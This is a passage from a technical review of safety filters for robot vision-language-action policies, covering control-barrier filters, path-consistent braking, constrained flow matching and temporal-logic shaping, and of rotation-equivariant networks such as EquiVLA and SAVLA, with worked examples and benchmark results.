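*VLSA* calls this effect safety-induced distribution shift. AEGIS sometimes avoided an obstacle by pushing the gripper to a height that was rare in π0.5's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its goal. Longer tasks give this more chances to happen, which may be why AEGIS lowered task success only in the Long suite.

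Wilkinson and colleagues found a larger loss with their whole-arm filter, VLPSA, in SafeLIBERO's Object suite, where the robot puts groceries in a basket:

| Object suite | Task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.5% | 26.8% | 20.8% |
| With AEGIS | 68.2% | 73.5% | 55.0% |
| With VLPSA | 39.0% | 94.2% | 38.2% |

Without a filter, 28.7% of episodes completed the task but included a collision. VLPSA cut that share to 0.8% and nearly doubled safe success. However, 56% of its episodes avoided collisions but did not complete the task, compared with 18.5% for AEGIS.

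Distribution shift explains only some of these failures. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the policy sometimes left its path after a correction and then tried to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. In other episodes, the policy's immediate goal was unsafe and the robot needed a longer detour, particularly when it was already holding something. Protecting the held object was probably not the main cause, because task success was about the same without that protection (38.0%).

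### Why a one-step filter gets stuck

A CBF filter chooses the safe action closest to the policy's current one, but it does not compare routes. If a gripper moves straight toward the centre of a round bottle, with its target behind the bottle, the correction acts only along the line between gripper and bottle. The gripper therefore slows to a stop, because the correction adds no sideways speed to take it around the bottle.

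Going around the bottle would require moving sideways first. But stopping differs from the nominal action by 0.5 m/s, while moving sideways at 0.3 m/s differs from it by 0.58 m/s, so the filter stops the gripper. If the gripper arrives 5° off centre, it keeps about 9% of its speed along the bottle's surface and slowly slides around. In a gap between two bottles, it may be unable to slide past.

The policy then receives images of an arm stopped in front of a bottle and may keep issuing the command that brought the arm there. VLPSA reduces one source of drift by joining the positions in an action chunk into a continuous path and steering back toward that path after each correction. Its filter chooses a velocity for only one moment at a time, so it cannot plan a detour.

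### Braking along the planned path

A robot can avoid unfamiliar positions by slowing down along its planned path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) call this path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. PACS is meant for moving hazards, such as a person's hand, that may leave the path again.

PACS works as follows:

1. It adds the joint movements in the action chunk to the arm's current joint angles, which gives a series of waypoints.
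2. It computes the fastest trajectory through these waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. At every safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking motion along the same path.
4. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during this motion, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time.
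5. If the combined motion is safe, the robot executes the next piece. Otherwise it executes the last braking motion that passed the check.

The check requires that, at every moment $t$ of the motion,

$$C_{\text{robot}}(t) \cap C_{\text{person}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{robot}}(t) \leq T_{\text{safe}} .$$

The sets $C$ are the reachable spaces, and $T_{\text{robot}}$ is the arm's kinetic energy. With $T_{\text{safe}} = 0$, the arm must have stopped before contact becomes possible. Tasks that involve touching a person need a higher limit. Römer and colleagues allow 0.265 J for a free hand, 0.014 J for a hand that the robot could clamp against something, and 0.001 J near the eyes. For an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 cm/s.

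For example, an arm that moves toward a hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 seconds and 6.25 cm to stop. A hand that can move at up to 2 m/s can cover 50 cm in that time, so the check fails if the hand is closer than about 56 cm. At half the speed, the arm can work to within about 27 cm of the hand. These figures leave out sensor errors and the short movement before braking starts, both of which PACS includes.

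The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts a new piece of its trajectory only if a verified stop follows it, so a verified stop is always available. The proof requires a safe starting position and known upper bounds on tracking error, measurement error, sensor delay, and the speed and acceleration of moving objects. The guarantee applies to any action chunk, however unusual. However, a person can still walk into the stopped arm, and the guarantee does not cover objects that the sensors miss.

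Braking keeps the robot's positions familiar to the policy but changes their timing. Römer and colleagues therefore give their real-world policies camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so that a slowed arm looks the same to the policy as one moving through the same position at normal speed. This would work less well for a policy such as π0.7, which receives several seconds of camera history and could respond to the unusual speed.

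They tested PACS in simulation on three manipulation tasks with a ball moving across the table. The policy was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, and each method had 100 runs per task:

| Method | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety filter | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, filter switched off | 70% |
| PACS, arm must stop before contact | 69% |
| PACS, contact energy limited | 72% |
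| CBF filter | 4% |

The braking itself barely reduced performance. The drop from 91% to 70% came from a change of controller, probably because converting gripper movements into joint movements introduced small errors. Treating the chunk as one trajectory also helped. A version that planned a separate motion for each action averaged 41% with the stopping rule and 44% with the energy limit.

The CBF result is much worse than the SafeLIBERO results, where AEGIS raised task success. The ball kept moving in the CBF tests, and a small policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations may recover less well than π0.5. The comparison shows that corrections can ruin a policy's performance, but not how often this would happen with a larger model.

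A real Franka arm sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The researchers tested a diffusion policy on all three tasks and also tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the handover, with 30 runs per setting. Average task success was 79% without PACS and 80% with it. The unfiltered policies violated the safety rule in every run, for 56% of the time on average, while the policies filtered with PACS never violated it. A violation means the arm moved too fast when contact was possible in the worst case, so the unfiltered arm did not necessarily hit anyone. In the sorting task, success was 43% with the CBF filter and 80% with PACS. Recorded paths show that the CBF filter pushed the arm away from the demonstrated positions.

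PACS does not help the gripper in front of the bottle. The filter can change only the gripper's speed, so the gripper would stop and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

### Correcting a chunk while it forms

A robot can get around a static obstacle if its action chunk already contains the detour. Flow matching builds the chunk from noise in several steps, so a correction can be applied between steps, and the network can then adapt the rest of the motion in the steps that remain.

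English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply this to π0.5, which generates a chunk of ten actions in ten denoising steps. After each step, their method adds up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict ten future gripper positions. For position $j$, the barrier $B_j$ is the distance between the gripper and the obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm. The method requires

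$$B_j \geq (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,10 ,$$

with $\gamma = 0.9$. A clearance of 10 cm may therefore shrink to 1 cm in one action, but not to zero. If the chunk $\mathbf a$ breaks this condition anywhere, the method finds the smallest correction $\delta$ that repairs it,

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_j(\mathbf a+\delta) \geq (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}(\mathbf a+\delta) \;\text{ for all } j ,$$

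and passes $\mathbf a + \delta$ to the next denoising step.

Minimising the squared correction spreads a detour over the whole chunk. Suppose the tenth position has to move 5 cm to the side. Changing only the last action gives a squared correction of $5^2 = 25$, while changing each of the ten actions by 0.5 cm gives a total of $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$. The gripper therefore starts to turn while the obstacle is still some distance away. The method can plan only ten actions ahead, which is half a second at 20 actions a second.

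Corrections in the first few denoising steps are mostly unrelated to the final motion, because the chunk is still mostly noise and its predicted path is close to a random walk. The network can also undo a correction in later steps. The correction after the last step matters most for safety, since the robot executes its result. If the solver succeeds there, all ten predicted positions satisfy the condition.

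English and colleagues do not prove that the executed chunk is safe. Their problem is nonlinear, so the solver may fail to find a valid correction. The method also models each obstacle as a sphere, protects only the gripper and uses an approximate distance that can be too large. For example, the gripper's ellipsoid has semi-axes of 6 and 12 cm in two directions. If an obstacle's centre is 10 cm from the gripper's centre along each of these directions, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 cm from the obstacle's centre to the gripper's surface, but the true distance is 5.9 cm. Such errors can use up much of the 1 cm margin.

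They tested the method on SafeLIBERO:

| | Collision avoidance | Task success | Task success, Long suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| English and colleagues | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The gain in the Long suite is what one would expect if corrections during generation reduce distribution shift, but the methods were not compared on equal terms. The figures for π0.5 and AEGIS match the translation-only results in *VLSA*, where AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, while the new method received exact positions from the simulator. The new method also seems to have had more time per episode. *VLSA* ended Object episodes after 300 steps, but English and colleagues report an average of 306 steps in that suite and 484 for one of its tasks. Better obstacle information probably does not explain the whole gap in the Long suite,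 because AEGIS completed only 45.0% of those tasks even when Wilkinson and colleagues told it which object was the obstacle. The results are promising, but a test with the same time limits and information for each method would be much more convincing.

*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* also places a CBF inside the denoising process. It combines several constraints into one smooth barrier with a log-sum-exp function, which has the standard form

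$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i} .$$

This value is never larger than the smallest $h_i$. With clearances of 3 and 5 cm and $\kappa = 1$ per centimetre, it is 2.87 cm. The method is intended to combine a vision-language-action model with formal CBF guarantees.

Any such guarantee has to deal with the random starting point. An ordinary CBF keeps a system safe if it starts safe, but a chunk of pure noise may pass straight through an obstacle. Suppose $b$ is the smallest clearance along the chunk, and the denoising satisfies $db/d\tau \geq -\gamma b$ from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. Then

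$$b(1) \geq b(0)\,e^{-\gamma} .$$

If the noise starts 10 cm inside the obstacle and $\gamma = 3$, the finished chunk may still cut 5 mm into it. A larger gain shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. Guaranteeing safety therefore requires either a condition that forces $b$ to reach zero before denoising ends or a final correction of the finished chunk. Methods that only add the gradient of a collision cost at each step make safe chunks more likely but don't guarantee them.

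Motion planners used these ideas before they reached VLAs. *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) introduced barrier functions for flow matching that keep a planned trajectory in safe regions, including around obstacles absent from the training data. *SafeFlowMatcher* instead generates a whole candidate path first and then corrects it with a CBF-based quadratic program, because constraints on unfinished samples can distort the path or trap it near an obstacle. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* similarly argues that repeatedly projecting noisy trajectories takes a lot of computation and itself causes distribution shift. After a correction, the network may receive intermediate chunks that differ from those in its training. English and colleagues' corrections each took less than a millisecond, so computation time is a weaker objection for a short chunk and a single guarded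 body.

Training with the constraint could reduce this mismatch. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) imposes limits on parts of the action chunk that depend on the current observation. Its method is differentiable, so training can account for the limits. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) proposes a differentiable safeguard for cases where the system can only check whether an action is feasible and has no formula for the boundary.

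### Rules about time and order

Some safety rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a robot may have to stay out of zone A until a door is open. A fixed set of safe positions cannot express this rule, because the same position is forbidden at first and allowed later.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules of this kind. If $A$ means "the robot is in zone A" and $D$ means "the door is open", the rule with a limit of 60 time steps is

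$$\varphi = (\neg A)\; U_{[0,60]}\; D .$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $U$ means "until". The rule holds exactly when the door is open at some step between 0 and 60 and the robot stays out of zone A up to and including that step. STL also has the operators $G$, for conditions that must always hold, and $F$, for conditions that must hold at least once. It gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule with some margin. For "always stay out of zone A", the score is the robot's smallest distance from the zone.

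*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL rules on policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "move ahead" or "rotate left". The policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$. The method needs a model of how actions move the robot and a helper policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For each action, the method simulates taking that action and then following the helper policy until the time limit. It sets $J(a) = 1$ if the complete run satisfies the rule and $J(a) = 0$ otherwise.

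The method then looks for new probabilities $\pi^*$ that allow only actions with $J = 1$ and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original ones:

$$\min_{\pi^*} \sum_a \pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,J(a) = 1 .$$

The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\pi^*(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda J(a)}$, so all actions with the same $J$ are rescaled by the same factor. The constraint then forces the probability of every action with $J = 0$ to zero. If $S$ is the set of allowed actions, the solution is

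$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b \in S}\pi(b)} \;\text{ for } a \in S, \qquad \pi^*(a) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the robot opens the door by reaching a switch three moves to its left, and zone A lies straight ahead. The original policy prefers to go forward:

| Action | Original probability | Allowed at step 20? | New probability | Allowed at step 57? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
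| Forward | 0.6 | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| Left | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 | yes | 1 |
| Right | 0.1 | yes | 0.25 | no | 0 |

At step 20, only the forward move breaks the rule, and left remains three times as likely as right. At step 57, the robot has just enough time to reach the switch, so moving right would make the rule impossible to satisfy. The KL divergence is 0.92 at step 20 and 1.20 at step 57. It equals $-\log$ of the total probability that the original policy gave to the allowed actions, so it grows as the rule excludes more of what the policy was likely to do.

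SafeDec, an earlier method by Kapoor and colleagues, applies STL rules through constrained decoding, which suppresses forbidden options as a model chooses its output. According to Yüksel and Aksaray, SafeDec predicts only one step ahead. It can keep a robot out of a zone, but at step 57 it would allow the move to the right because that move does not enter zone A.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot satisfies the rule if the model of its motion is exact and the helper policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state. The robot then always has at least one allowed action, the one the helper policy chooses. If the model is wrong and no action is allowed, the robot follows the helper policy without a guarantee that it will satisfy the rule.

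They tested the method on three navigation policies in a simulated house. In one demonstration, a robot told to find an alarm clock had to dock at a charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 and never enter the bedroom. It docked first and then found a second clock in the bathroom. In the main experiment, the robot had to find a laptop while also visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. The researchers trained the helper policy in two ways and ran each combination 200 times. Every run with the method satisfied the rule, and no run without it did. The success rates for finding the laptop were:

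| Policy | Training | No rule | Helper policy 1 | Helper policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | reinforcement learning | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC, the policy trained only by imitation, lost the most. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this to distribution shift. Reinforcement learning prepares a policy for such shift by exposing it to its own mistakes, but most robot foundation models are closer to SPOC in how they are trained. The second helper policy probably allowed fewer actions and so forced larger changes. The perfect record on the rule is weak evidence about real robots, because the proof assumes an exact motion model and the tests modelled the robot as a single point in a house with a known floor plan.

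The method also requires a list of actions with probabilities, which a flow-matching policy does not provide. Sampling chunks from such a policy until one passes the check would give the same kind of distribution. This would take 2.5 attempts on average if 40% of chunks passed, and 100 if only 1% did.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees | Reported computing time |
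|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | the current action | the gripper avoids one obstacle, if perception is correct | 0.36 ms per action |
| PACS | speed along the path | at any contact with a tracked moving object, the arm has stopped or stays below an energy limit | 0.20 ms per safety step, plus about 5 ms per new trajectory |
| English and colleagues | the chunk during generation | no proof for the executed chunk | under 1 ms per correction |
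| Yüksel and Aksaray | action probabilities | the robot satisfies the whole rule, if its motion model is exact | none given |

PACS stays closest to the policy's intended positions because it never leaves the path, but it can delay the robot indefinitely. English and colleagues' method changes the path, and the network can adapt to most of the changes but not to the last correction, which comes too late. Temporal-logic shaping keeps the relative probabilities of all allowed actions but can send the robot into rooms that the policy would not have visited. The studies used different tasks and policies, so their success rates cannot show which method causes the least distribution shift.

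The methods also suit different hazards. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a mechanism that acts only on whole chunks responds late when something enters the workspace. A robot could correct its chunks to steer around a bottle, then use path-consistent braking if a hand appears during the movement. The PACS proof would still apply because it does not depend on how the path was generated, but none of these studies tested the combination.

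## Symmetry built into the network

The methods so far correct or reshape the actions a policy proposes. Building symmetry into the network changes the policy itself, to help with scenes that differ from the training data only by a rotation. Suppose every demonstration shows a mug to the right of the gripper. A mug at the same distance behind the gripper is a new situation for an ordinary network, even though the demonstrated motion, rotated by 90°, would pick it up. Designers can make the network's actions rotate with the scene, so the policy doesn't have to learn this rule from demonstrations.

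### Equivariance and invariance

A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly:

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x) .$$

Here $f$ is the policy, $x$ is the observation and $g$ is a rotation about the vertical axis. Suppose the policy responds to a scene by moving the gripper by $(0.10,\,0)$ m, which is 10 cm along the table's x-axis. If the whole scene turns anticlockwise by 90°, including the gripper, an equivariant policy outputs

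$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.10\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 0.10\end{pmatrix} \text{ m}.$$

After a turn of 45°, it outputs about $(0.07,\,0.07)$ m.

Other parts of the action should be invariant, which means that $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$. For example, picking up a strawberry requires the same gripper height and grip width whichever way the table faces. The designer has to specify which parts of the action turn and which do not.

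### Rotated examples and built-in symmetry

Developers can teach an ordinary network this behaviour by training it on rotated copies of the demonstrations. This is a soft constraint, because the trained network may still respond differently to two orientations of the same scene. An equivariant network satisfies the equation for any values of its weights, so its symmetry is a hard constraint.

Frame averaging turns an ordinary network into an equivariant one. It runs the network on several rotated copies of the input, turns each output back and takes the average. With four rotations, an inconsistent network might give these motions:

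| Rotation of the input | Network's output (cm) | Output turned back (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 90° | (2, 8) | (8, −2) |
| 180° | (−8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −10) | (10, 0) |

The average is (9, −0.5). If someone turns the real scene by 90°, the network processes the same four images in a different order, and the average becomes (0.5, 9). That is exactly the first motion turned by 90°, however inconsistent the original network was. This method requires four runs of the network instead of one.

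Alternatively, designers can tie the network's weights. Suppose a feature consists of eight numbers, one for each of eight directions, and turning the scene by 45° moves each number one place along. An ordinary linear layer that maps eight numbers to eight numbers has 64 independent weights. The layer is equivariant only if the weight between two places depends only on how far apart they are, counting in one direction around the circle, which leaves eight independent weights.

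### EquiVLA

Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *EquiVLA*, use both techniques in a vision-language-action model. They start from GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia with a flow-matching action head. EquiVLA keeps the backbone's weights frozen and computes an action chunk as follows:

1. It turns the image from the overhead camera to eight orientations, 45° apart, and runs the vision network on each. Every run produces a grid of tokens, which are vectors that each describe one patch of the image.
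2. Turning an image moves its patches, so the tokens for a strawberry end up in a different place on each grid. EquiVLA moves all tokens back to their original places, adjusts their direction features to match, and averages the eight grids. The result is an equivariant stream that preserves where things are.
3. It also averages the grids without moving the tokens back. This gives an invariant stream, which no longer shows where things are. The frozen language model receives this stream together with the wrist-camera image and the instruction.
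4. A small adapter mixes the language model's output with the equivariant stream. The mixing proportions depend only on invariant quantities, so the mixture stays equivariant.
5. An action head with tied weights generates the action chunk from the mixture.

Flow matching starts from noise that has no preferred direction, so rotating the scene rotates the distribution of possible action chunks. A single chunk rotates exactly only if its starting noise rotates too, so two runs in different orientations can differ, after correcting for the rotation, as much as two runs in the same orientation.

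The symmetry is exact in only part of the system. A quarter turn maps a square grid of patches onto itself, but after a 45° turn, most patches land between grid positions, and EquiVLA assigns them to the nearest one. On a 16 × 16 grid, turning twice can place up to 80 of the 256 tokens differently than turning once by the same total angle. The vision stage is therefore only approximately equivariant. The action head is exactly equivariant for the eight rotations it was built for, but not for a turn of 10°.

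Ha and colleagues measured the remaining error by rotating 500 observations to each of the eight angles and comparing the predicted actions with correctly rotated ones. The average error was 7.75 for GR00T N1.5, 0.84 with only the action head replaced, and 0.28 for the full system.

The new action head has to be trained from scratch because the original head's weights do not follow the tied pattern. In the example above, 64 independently trained weights will almost never reduce to eight. EquiVLA therefore loses whatever the original head learned from large robot datasets. It also takes 194 ms per step, compared with 64 ms for GR00T N1.5, so its actions are based on older images. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels almost 10 cm in 194 ms, compared with about 3 cm in 64 ms.

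EquiVLA nevertheless completed more tasks than GR00T N1.5:

| Test | GR00T N1.5 | EquiVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average task success | 78.1% | 92.6% |
| CALVIN, average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Real robot, average success on five tasks | 54% | 72% |

Most of the gain in simulation came from the action head, which reached 91.0% on LIBERO and 3.89 on CALVIN without the changes to the vision stage. On the real robot, each policy had 20 trials per task. The largest gains were in stacking a triangular block on a square one (10 successes instead of 3) and placing a letter "I" next to an "A" (19 instead of 13). Each policy folded shorts in 17 of its 20 trials.

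The letter task shows a limit of this kind of symmetry. Ha and colleagues call it their strongest real-robot test of rotational generalisation, but only the "I" appeared at arbitrary angles, while the "A" stayed at a corner of the table. The equation $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$ applies only when the whole scene turns, so it does not determine what the policy does when only one block turns. The improvement is real, but it must come partly from better learning with tied weights rather than directly from the guarantee.

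### Scenes at unfamiliar angles

The standard benchmarks do not test unfamiliar orientations. LIBERO presents its scenes in their usual orientation, and the CALVIN test uses an environment that is also in the training data. An appendix to *EquiVLA* describes a more direct test on LIBERO's Object suite. The researchers rotated the objects and the gripper by up to 25° in either direction, in steps of 5°, and kept the camera view fixed.

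| Turn | GR00T N1.5 | Equivariant action head only | EquiVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 83.4% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| +10° | 25.0% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Average over 11 angles | 33.0% | 40.3% | 43.7% |

The equivariant versions handled small turns better, but a 10° turn cut EquiVLA's success rate by almost half. Beyond 15°, all three models did badly. The researchers attribute this to the camera's slant and to demonstrations that varied little in orientation. None of the turns was a multiple of 45°, so the action head's exact symmetry did not apply to them.

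*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an action head that is exactly equivariant for every angle. The head keeps ordinary numbers separate from three-dimensional vectors that rotate with the scene, and it changes vectors only by adding them or multiplying them by invariant numbers. A standard activation function would break the symmetry. For example, setting negative components to zero would leave $(0.10,\,0)$ unchanged but turn $(-0.10,\,0)$ into no motion.

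SAVLA also freezes the GR00T N1.5 backbone, but it runs the backbone on only one version of the main camera image. A small network estimates how far the scene has turned from its orientation in the demonstrations. SAVLA then warps the image back to that orientation for the backbone and passes the estimated angle to the action head through a set of reference points on the table.

The researchers tested turns from −30° to +30° in steps of 5°, with 200 episodes per angle for each of three training runs. Averaged over these angles, task success rose from 40.5% to 81.8% in the Spatial suite, from 26.0% to 53.9% in the Object suite and from 41.5% to 90.4% in the Goal suite. In the Long suite, it rose only from 22.7% to 25.4%.

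On the Goal suite, they also compared SAVLA with GR00T N1.5 trained on rotated examples. They made these examples either by warping the original images or by rendering the simulated scene again from other camera positions:

| Policy | −30° to +30° | ±35° and ±45° |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| GR00T N1.5, warped examples | 69.1% | 24.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, re-rendered examples | 74.5% | 59.2% |
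| SAVLA | 90.4% | 64.5% |

Built-in symmetry clearly beat rotated examples over the range those examples covered. Outside that range, re-rendered examples came within about five percentage points of SAVLA. Re-rendering is easy in a simulator, but developers cannot re-render ordinary recordings of real robots, which gives SAVLA a practical advantage.

SAVLA's advantage was smaller on a real SO-101 arm. Across seven rotation angles from −30° to +30°, it completed 57.1% of pick-and-place episodes, compared with 47.9% for GR00T N1.5. With 140 episodes per policy, this difference could be due to chance. SAVLA's success rate also fell from 75% at 0° to 45% at both −30° and +30°, so the complete system was far from equivariant in practice.

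The two studies also report different baseline scores. GR00T N1.5 averaged 78.1% on LIBERO in *EquiVLA* but 86.5% in *SAVLA*, where it had a smaller action head trained from scratch. The training schedules differed, and *SAVLA* used the best of several checkpoints. Part of EquiVLA's reported gain may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Results also conflict on whether symmetry helps most when data are scarce. In theory, symmetry under eight rotations can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of eight. SAVLA's lead on LIBERO grew from 5.1 percentage points with all demonstrations to 8.8 with a tenth of them. EquiVLA's lead shrank from 14.5 points to 1.8 as data were reduced, although EquiVLA concludes that the benefit is greatest with little data.

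In *SymVD*, Choi, Kim and Han (2026) train an equivariant network through reinforcement learning and partial imitation of a larger, fine-tuned VLA. The network copies only the invariant parts of the VLA's actions, such as height and grip width, and learns horizontal motion by trial and error. In two simulated tasks, it received higher rewards than the VLA. In the abstract, they claim better generalisation to unseen transformations, but no experiment tests rotations withheld from training, so the results add little evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

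### Repeating a harmful action

If a policy hits a glass by moving $(0.10,\,0)$ m, an equivariant policy hits it by moving $(0,\,0.10)$ m once the scene has turned by 90°. More generally, let $C(x,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ causes a collision in scene $x$ and 0 otherwise. If everything relevant turns together, then $C(g\cdot x,\,g\cdot a) = C(x,a)$. An equivariant policy $\pi$ gives the turned action the same probability as the original one, so

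$$P(\text{collision}\mid g\cdot x) = \sum_a \pi(g\cdot a\mid g\cdot x)\,C(g\cdot x,\,g\cdot a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,C(x,a) = P(\text{collision}\mid x) .$$

A policy that hits the glass in 20% of runs in one orientation will also hit it in 20% of runs in every other orientation that its symmetry covers.

Equivariance can still improve safety. Suppose an ordinary policy hits the glass in 5% of runs when the scene faces the same way as in the demonstrations, and in 40% of runs otherwise. An equivariant policy with the same 5% collision rate in the familiar orientation would have that rate in every orientation. But if the demonstrators brushed against the glass, the equivariant policy would learn to do so in every orientation too.

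Symmetry also reduces the amount of testing needed. If 500 runs in one orientation produce no collisions, the upper limit of about 0.6% on the collision rate applies to all eight orientations, so engineers don't need 3,500 further runs. This holds only if both the policy and its surroundings are exactly symmetric, which has not been shown for any of the complete systems described here.

Building symmetry into a network also does not enable it to distinguish good tasks from bad ones. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in the ethics statement of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* that their method is "agnostic to the morality of the actions" that people train robots to perform.

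### Where the assumed symmetry fails

A robot arm is bolted down on one side of its table, so it does not turn with the scene. Suppose its base is 60 cm from the centre of the table and a strawberry lies halfway between them, 30 cm from each. After the objects make a half turn about the centre, the strawberry is 90 cm from the base, out of reach for an arm that can extend 85 cm. An equivariant policy still commands the original motion, rotated with the objects. Even if the strawberry stays within reach, the elbow may have to sweep through a different part of the room, or a joint may hit its limit.

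The rotation tests in *SAVLA* do not cover this problem. The researchers left the objects in place, moved the camera around the scene, and converted the robot's measurements and actions to match, so the arm kept working in its usual positions.

When a safety layer such as ATACOM enforces joint limits, the corrected motion may not be equivariant even if the nominal action is, because the limits stay fixed while the scene turns. The layer's safety guarantee still holds, because it applies to any nominal action, but engineers can no longer assume that a test result in one orientation applies to the others.

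A wall or shelf that stays in place while the objects rotate can also break the symmetry. If the wall is in the camera's view, the new image is not a rotated copy of the old one, so an equivariant network can output something other than the rotated motion. If the wall is out of view, the new image looks like a rotated copy, and the network must output the rotated motion even when the wall is in the way.

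In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated grid world. The agents' input included their own position and the goal's, but not the fixed obstacles. As the researchers added obstacles, the strictly equivariant agent's performance declined fastest.

They also explain why a single obstacle can do harm far away from it. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each action partly from the values of the states that follow, so an error beside one obstacle spreads to states that lead there. If the symmetry causes an error of at most $\delta$ in a single update, the final values can be wrong by up to

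$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where the discount $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can grow a hundredfold. A policy trained purely by imitation does not use such values, so this argument does not carry over to most robot foundation models.

Chang and colleagues propose using symmetry only where it holds. They train one equivariant and one ordinary network to predict the result of each action, and switch to an ordinary policy wherever the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount. Their agent kept performing well as the number of obstacles grew. On a simulated UR5e arm, where collisions and awkward joint positions broke the symmetry, strictly equivariant training became unstable or collapsed, while the mixed method remained stable. The researchers measured rewards, not collisions, and have not yet extended the method to camera images.

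Slanted cameras cause a different problem, because turning objects on a table is not the same as turning a picture of them. SAVLA corrects for the slant with a formula that is exact only for points on the tabletop. Suppose a bottle 10 cm tall stands at the centre of rotation, with the camera 1 m above the table and 1 m to one side of the bottle. In the image, the top of the bottle covers a point on the table 11 cm behind its base. If the scene turns by 30°, the warped image puts the top almost 6 cm from where it should be. Test results also suggest that this correction is a weakness. Giving SAVLA the true angle raised its success on the Goal suite only from 90.4% to 90.9%, but giving it a correctly rendered image raised success to 97.3%.

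Gravity limits the symmetry to rotations about the vertical axis. A motion that carries a full cup across a table still works if it is rotated with the table about that axis, but tilting the motion by 90° empties the cup. EquiVLA builds in only these rotations. SAVLA's action head is equivariant to tilts too, but it receives the direction of gravity as an input. If the scene tilts and gravity doesn't, the full input is not just a rotated copy of the original, so equivariance doesn't require the head to tilt its motion.

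### How much harm a wrong symmetry does

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023), Wang and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of equivariance with handwritten digits. Requiring a network to give a digit the same label after a half turn is correct for 0, which still looks like a 0, and incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. The symmetry is extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit the network will have to classify.

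An incorrect symmetry limits performance however much data the network has. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of images in which three toy ducks had turned by one of eight angles. The network had to identify the angle, but the researchers reversed the sign of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. An invariant network cannot use left and right in this way. Reversing the sign makes no difference for 0° and 180°, and for the other six angles the network can be right only half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most

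$$\tfrac{2}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 62.5\% ,$$

which matched the experiment. In simulated robot tasks with randomly mirrored camera images, an equivariant policy learned almost nothing, while an ordinary one still learned useful behaviour.

An extrinsic symmetry can help. A fixed, slanted camera never produces a picture of the table turned on its side, so a rule about such pictures does not directly force any mistakes. In five simulated manipulation tasks with a slanted camera, the equivariant policy outperformed every ordinary policy that Wang and colleagues tried. Its performance declined as they lowered the camera, especially between 30° and 15° above the table. Approximate symmetry can therefore be worth having for task success, even though it offers no guarantee.

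### Collisions and symmetric policies

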